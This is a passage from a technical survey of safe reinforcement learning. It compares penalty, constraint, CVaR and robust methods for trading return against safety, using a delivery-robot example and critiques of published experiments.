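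With five observations, the Bayesian average removed about 70 per cent of the gap between the best-estimate method and the optimum. Adding CVaR narrowed the gap further, so caution about the environment improved average performance here. In a second task, where the loss was the KL divergence from an expert's state occupancy, the Bayesian method's loss was again lower and less variable than the best-estimate method's.

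The comparison with the worst-case method is less clear because that method used a different learning algorithm. With five observations, its standard errors are between 0.7 and 0.9, so the results don't show whether a radius of 20 is worse than a radius of 1.

### Needless timidity

The usual objection to worst-case training is that the agent gives up reward to guard against possibilities that are very unlikely. For the delivery robot at $c=0.02$, only the smallest limit in the set matters:

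| Smallest plausible limit | Wet share | Reward per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 |

If the designer adds 0.05 to the set as a remote possibility, the robot gives up the wet route entirely. Sets that are reasonable separately can also be impossible to satisfy together. If the limit may be as low as 0.1 and the dry route may flood on 10 per cent of trips, no policy stays below the limit in the worst case.

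Averaging over the set is less severe. If every limit between 0.1 and 0.2 is equally likely and the robot minimises its average barrier penalty, it takes the wet route on about 8.4 per cent of trips and earns 0.634. It still stays within the lowest limit, but by a smaller margin. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes a related compromise for transition probabilities, in which the agent optimises its expected result over a chosen quantile of the uncertainty set.

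A designer can also use data to choose the size of the set. After 20 dry trips, with the same prior as before, the flood rate is below 0.133 with 95 per cent probability, and after 200 dry trips it is below 0.015. With many states, the designer has to decide whether the 95 per cent applies to each state or to all of them together. If 100 independent sets each contain the truth with 95 per cent probability, the chance that all of them do is 0.6 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent requires much wider sets, and the agent then plans for the worst in every state at once.

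The size of the KL radius can be misleading. If the estimated probability of an event is 0.02, a radius of 0.05 allows it to rise to about 0.08, a radius of 1 allows 0.43, and a radius of 20 allows certainty. But if the event never occurred in the data and its estimated probability is zero, no radius allows it. An event with probability 0.02 will be absent from five observations about nine times in ten, which may partly explain why the worst-case method did poorly with so little data.

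Watching more trips cannot narrow the range for the exposure limit, because the trips don't show how much exposure is acceptable. The designer needs accident records or a decision from whoever is responsible for safety. If either raises the lower end of the range from 0.1 to 0.15, the robot can earn 0.02 more per step with the same guarantee.

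## Setting the exchange rate between return and safety

Every proposal so far has a setting that determines how much return the agent gives up for safety: a caution weight, a limit, a risk parameter or the size of an uncertainty set. The table compares the main proposals with an approach that sets limits on the worst time steps, developed in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025).

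| Proposal | What it measures | Source of danger information | When caution acts | Guarantee | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | a function of the average occupancy | designer, demonstrations or reward | training | near-optimal score if the penalty is convex with a bounded slope | two small grid tasks |
| *TRAM* | stored risk of each old policy | designer, after training | when the agent acts | return at least that of the safest old policy, but no risk limit | grids, robot arm, Safety-Gymnasium |
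| Laidlaw and colleagues | distance from trusted occupancy | trusted policy | training | lower bound on true reward | five environments, weights chosen with hindsight |
| *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* | worst cost over a set of utilities | designer's uncertainty set | training | usually a stationary point | two convergence tests, no baseline |
| Santos and colleagues (2026) | entropic risk of each run's cost | designer's cost function | when the agent acts | optimal in the limit of many simulations | small grids, 128 runs per setting |
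| Moghimi and Ku | spectral risk of the return | reward | training | steady improvement in small problems | medical, robot and portfolio simulators |
| Lee and colleagues | CVaR of the cost per time step | designer's cost signal | training | exact duality under conditions | eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, no constrained baseline |

The tests by Laidlaw and colleagues are the most demanding, because they score agents on a true reward that the agents didn't train on. But these experiments don't compare the proposals with one another, so they can't show which proposal gives the most safety for a given loss of return.

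### Why the caution weight has no natural scale

The caution weight $c$ is an amount of reward per unit of the caution function, so it depends on the units of both. If a programmer multiplies all rewards by ten, a penalty on danger exposure needs a weight ten times larger to give the same policy, while a penalty on per-step variance needs a weight ten times smaller, as with the mean-variance objective. With KL divergence, the weight also depends on the base of the logarithm, because measuring the divergence in bits instead of natural units makes the penalty 1.44 times larger.

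Normalisation puts the factor of $1-\gamma$ from the first section into the exchange rate, because Zhang and colleagues compute the return from the unnormalised occupancy $\lambda$ but danger exposure, per-step variance and KL divergence from the normalised one. If a designer raises $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 and keeps the same weight in the paper's units, these penalties become ten times weaker relative to the reward. For peak risk over several tasks, the paper uses $\lambda$ in both terms, so the factor cancels.

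Useful weights vary widely between tasks, even when researchers choose them by the same rule. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looked for the weight with the fewest limit violations among those that didn't clearly reduce the return. This weight was 0.3 in two tasks, 1 in another and 10 in a fourth. In a fifth task, none of the tested weights met the rule.

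*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) proposes removing the units by rescaling the gradient of the cost, at each update, to the same length as the gradient of the return. A weight of 1 then gives the two equal influence. This makes tuning easier, but the designer still has to decide how many parcels are worth one collision.

### Limits and their prices

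It is often easier to decide how much danger is acceptable than to put a price on it. A constrained Markov decision process adds limits to the ordinary problem:

$$\max_d\;\langle d,r\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle d,g_i\rangle\le\delta_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Each $g_i(s,a)$ is a cost with limit $\delta_i$, and the flow constraints still apply. If the cost is 1 in dangerous states and 0 elsewhere, $\delta_i$ limits the occupancy of dangerous states. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard treatment.

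With $m$ limits, the problem is still a linear program, but an optimal policy may have to randomise. A corner of the feasible set has at most as many non-zero occupancies as there are flow equations and limits combined. Each state the agent visits has at least one non-zero occupancy, which leaves at most $m$ extra. So if any policy meets the limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most $m$ states.

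For the delivery robot with a limit of 0.2, the solution is again $p=0.2$, with a reward of 0.68 per step. The Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ turns the limit into a price for exposure:

$$\min_{\eta\ge0}\;\max_p\;\big\{0.6+0.4p-\eta\,(p-0.2)\big\}.$$

If $\eta$ is below 0.4, the best choice is $p=1$ and the score is $1-0.8\eta$. If $\eta$ is above 0.4, the best choice is $p=0$ and the score is $0.6+0.2\eta$. The lowest of these best scores is 0.68, at $\eta=0.4$. This value of $\eta$ is the rate at which the robot's return would grow if the limit were loosened, so raising the limit from 0.20 to 0.21 would earn 0.004 more per step. If the limit were so loose that it made no difference, the rate would be zero.

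But under the linear penalty $c\,p$ from the first section, the right exchange rate $c$ isn't enough to determine the right policy. The robot switches from always wet to always dry at $c=0.4$, where every $p$ scores the same, so no value of $c$ makes $p=0.2$ the only optimum.

Something similar can happen in larger problems. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested five fixed multipliers on a simulated drone under three cost limits. Three of the multipliers gave costs between 1.9 and 18 times the limit. The other two kept costs to at most 8 per cent of the limit but reduced the reward. A method that adjusted the multiplier during training gave costs between 23 and 85 per cent of the limit.

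The usual adjustment, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, raises the multiplier when the cost is over the limit and lowers it when the cost is under:

$$\eta\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\;\eta+\text{step}\times(\text{cost}-\text{limit})\big\}.$$

Suppose the delivery robot finds the best policy for the current price in every round. A round on the wet route exceeds the limit by 0.8, and a round on the dry route is 0.2 below it. With small steps, the price therefore rises once and falls four times before the cycle repeats. The average exposure over these rounds is exactly 0.2, but within each round the robot always takes the wet route or always takes the dry one. As with the algorithm from Zhang and colleagues, the designer has to use the average policy, not the last one.

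Stooke and colleagues reduce this kind of overshoot with a method from control engineering. The ordinary rule sets the penalty weight from accumulated violations alone, so the weight can stay high long after the agent has become safe. Their rule adds one term for the current violation and another for how quickly the cost is rising.

Limits and penalties also give the agent different incentives to reduce danger. Once the agent complies with a limit, it gets no credit for reducing danger further. As with peak risk, this suits a danger with a known tolerance, but not one where a trip just under the limit is as likely to injure somebody as a trip just over it. A penalty still rewards the agent for reducing that danger, but if the reward for the task is high enough, the agent will accept any amount of danger unless the penalty is a barrier.

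### Why curved penalties move smoothly

With a linear penalty, every wet trip costs the same, so either all of them are worthwhile or none are. With the penalty $c\,p^2$ from the first section, the cost of a little more wet driving is $2cp$, which rises with $p$. The robot adds wet trips until this equals the extra reward of 0.4, so

$$p=\frac{0.2}{c}\quad\text{for } c\ge0.2.$$

As $c$ rises from 0.2 to 1, the wet share falls steadily from 1 to 0.2. A barrier and a KL penalty also give a smooth response, but a concave penalty such as per-step variance doesn't.

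A designer can also combine a limit with curvature by using the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared term to the linear penalty. For the robot at $\eta=0.4$, subtracting $\tfrac12(p-0.2)^2$ breaks the tie between policies and makes $p=0.2$ the single best choice. Unlike with the pure quadratic penalty, the designer doesn't have to find $c=1$ first, because the multiplier adjusts to the limit.

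However, the strength of the curvature must also be set. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) varied it and found that training was most stable between 0.5 and 2. This range comes from particular tasks and depends on units, as $c$ does.

### Limits on the tail

An average within the limit can include a few very dangerous runs. In a simulated driving task in *Saute RL* (2022), an agent trained with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier had a mean cost of 16.65 per run but a 99th percentile of 64. A version that used CVaR reduced these to 1.02 and 39, while the task reward fell from 2.91 to 2.72. *Saute RL* proposes adding the remaining safety budget to the state, much like the accumulated exposure in the section on single runs. This method had a mean cost of 0.22, a 99th percentile of zero and a reward of 2.81.

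Lee and colleagues apply CVaR to time steps instead of runs. They draw a time step from the occupancy measure and limit the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases:

$$\min_t\Big\{t+\frac1\alpha\big\langle d,\;\max(g-t,0)\big\rangle\Big\}\le\delta.$$

This is the CVaR formula from earlier, rewritten for costs. The theory also covers optimized certainty equivalents, a larger family of risk measures that replace $\max(\cdot,0)/\alpha$ with other functions. Bonetti, Bisi and Restelli had already used such measures in the objective, but not in limits.

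Suppose a robot drives at speed 1 or speed 3. A limit of 2 on its average speed lets it drive fast half the time. If the limit instead applies to the average over the fastest 30 per cent of time steps, the robot may drive fast only 15 per cent of the time. This limit still depends only on the occupancy measure, so it can't distinguish the two coin policies from the section on single runs.

#### The duality result

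For a fixed threshold $t$, the tail limit is linear in $d$, so the problem is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. Choosing $t$ as well makes the problem non-convex. For example, suppose the tail speed must not exceed 2. A robot that always drives at speed 2 meets this limit exactly, and so does one that drives at speed 3 for 15 per cent of the time and at speed 1 otherwise. Averaging their occupancy measures gives a tail speed of 2.25, which exceeds the limit.

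Lee and colleagues therefore search for $t$ in an outer step and use Lagrange multipliers only in the inner problem, where $t$ is fixed. They apply a known theorem there: finding the best policy for each choice of multipliers, then choosing the multipliers with the lowest score, gives the same value as solving the constrained problem. The theorem requires bounded rewards and *Slater's condition*, which means that at least one policy must satisfy every constraint with some margin.

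If Slater's condition holds for every threshold in some region around the best one, searching over those thresholds and the Lagrange multipliers gives the exact value of the original problem. If the policy is a neural network, the error is at most of order $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how closely such networks can approximate any policy.

In practice, the designer doesn't know the region, so the algorithm searches all thresholds. It repeats two steps:

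1. It trains the policy with PPO on the modified reward $r+\eta\,\big(\delta-t-\max(g-t,0)/\alpha\big)$.
2. It collects new runs and takes one small gradient step on $\eta$ and one on $t$.

The convergence theorem guarantees only an approximately stationary point, and it assumes that the first step returns a nearly optimal policy each time. With noisy gradients, the bound on the number of rounds grows as $\epsilon^{-8}$ for a target error of $\epsilon$, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. The algorithm in the theorem returns the policy from a randomly chosen round. In the delivery robot's price cycle, this would mean a one-in-five chance of deploying a robot that always takes the wet route.

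#### What the experiments test

Lee and colleagues used $\alpha=0.3$ and added random noise to every action. In four navigation tasks, they compared their method with PPO without any limit:

| Task | Cost, PPO | Cost, tail limit | Reward, PPO | Reward, tail limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Button | 150.76 | 0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
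| Push | 38.48 | 0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The safety costs are impressively low, but in Button the agent lost 89 per cent of its reward. Each figure is also an average over only ten episodes. If the chance of a violation were 20 per cent per episode, ten episodes would still pass without one about one time in nine. Every episode started from the same state, which makes the tasks easier.

These four tasks don't test the tail measure either. The cost is 0 or 1 at each step, so its CVaR is the exposure divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. The limit was zero, and a CVaR of zero requires zero exposure, as would a limit of zero on the average cost. Slater's condition also fails because no policy can have a cost below zero, so the duality theorem doesn't apply to these runs. Lee and colleagues note that no other PPO-based method in the benchmark's published results reached zero cost, but training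 with a limit above zero doesn't require a method to reach zero cost.

The other four tasks are a better test because speed is a continuous quantity. The robots walk, hop, run or swim, and the limit for each was half the top speed it reached when trained without a limit. Over 100 evaluation episodes, the learned threshold $t$ matched the speed that the robot exceeded 30 per cent of the time, as the CVaR formula predicts. Training took up to 18 million steps and needed careful tuning of the step sizes. The experiments did not compare the method with a limit on average speed, so the results show that it works as designed but not what the tail measure adds.

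### Drawing the frontier

A single risk limit gives one pair of values for return and risk. A return-safety frontier gives the highest return available at each level of risk, so a designer can see how much return a stricter limit would lose.

Suppose the delivery robot gains a third route that crosses a fifth as much wet floor as the wet route and earns 0.8. Sweeping the exposure limit gives this frontier:

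| Exposure limit | Best mix of routes | Reward per step | Price of the limit |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | half dry, half third route | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.6 | half third route, half wet | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | all wet | 1.0 | 0 |

The exchange rate is the slope of the frontier, which is 1 for limits below 0.2 and 0.25 for limits between 0.2 and 1. At a limit of 0.2, the robot always takes the third route. Sweeping a linear weight $c$ finds only the corners of the frontier, where the robot always takes the same route: the dry route for $c$ above 1, the third route for $c$ between 0.25 and 1, and the wet route for $c$ below 0.25. To find the points in between, the designer has to sweep a limit or the weight on a convex penalty.

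With neural networks, changing the cost limit can fail to change the agent's behavior. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a PPO agent with a Lagrange multiplier on a simulated racing task, using cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The return stayed at about 63.8 and the cost stayed between 40.7 and 46.5, above all three limits. It is therefore better to plot the measured cost than the limit.

Few of the proposals in the opening table report a frontier. Zhang and colleagues don't vary $c$ in their experiments, and Lee and colleagues use one limit per task. *TRAM* comes closest for danger, reporting success and danger rates at several weights. Santos and colleagues report mean and worst costs at several risk parameters. Laidlaw and colleagues vary the weight but score each policy only on the true reward. In related work, Bisi and colleagues plot return against variance for their portfolio.

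### A benchmark of eight frontiers

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues drew frontiers for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). A robot has to navigate around hazards in four of the tasks and run without exceeding a speed limit in the other four. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, using ten random seeds per multiplier and 35 million steps per run.

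The frontiers had different shapes. In Button, the return rose fairly evenly with the allowed cost. In Circle, it rose steeply at low costs and then levelled off. In Hopper, it rose steeply below a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again.

The Hopper curve can't be the true frontier. An agent could choose at random before each run between a low-cost policy and a high-cost one. Its average cost and return would then lie on the straight line between those of the two policies, so the best achievable curve never gets steeper as the limit loosens. Either the trained policies in the dip fell short of the best achievable return, or smoothing distorted the curve.

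The multipliers are also hard to interpret as exchange rates between return and safety, because Spoor and colleagues rescaled the gradients as Stooke and colleagues had proposed. On the frontier, the return and cost gradients point the same way, and the rescaling makes them equally long, so they cancel only at a multiplier of 1. With exact gradients and unlimited training, any other multiplier would push the agent towards one end of the frontier. Points between the ends therefore depend on noise and on when training stops, which may partly explain the large differences between seeds.

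They then chose the best fixed multiplier for each of two cost limits per task and compared it with two automatic updates, the ordinary rule and one that added the term for the current violation. The average cost met the limit in 12 of 16 cases with the ordinary rule and in 9 of 16 with each of the other two methods. Some misses were tiny, such as a cost of 25.35 for a limit of 25. No method was best in every case, but the study tested the second update with only one setting, which switched off the term for rising costs.

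Some runs also broke the limit, which the averages don't show. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need. The effect on return depends on the task. When the researchers lowered the limit from 25 to 10 under the ordinary rule, the average return in Circle stayed at about 42, but in Goal it fell from 22.8 to 6.6.
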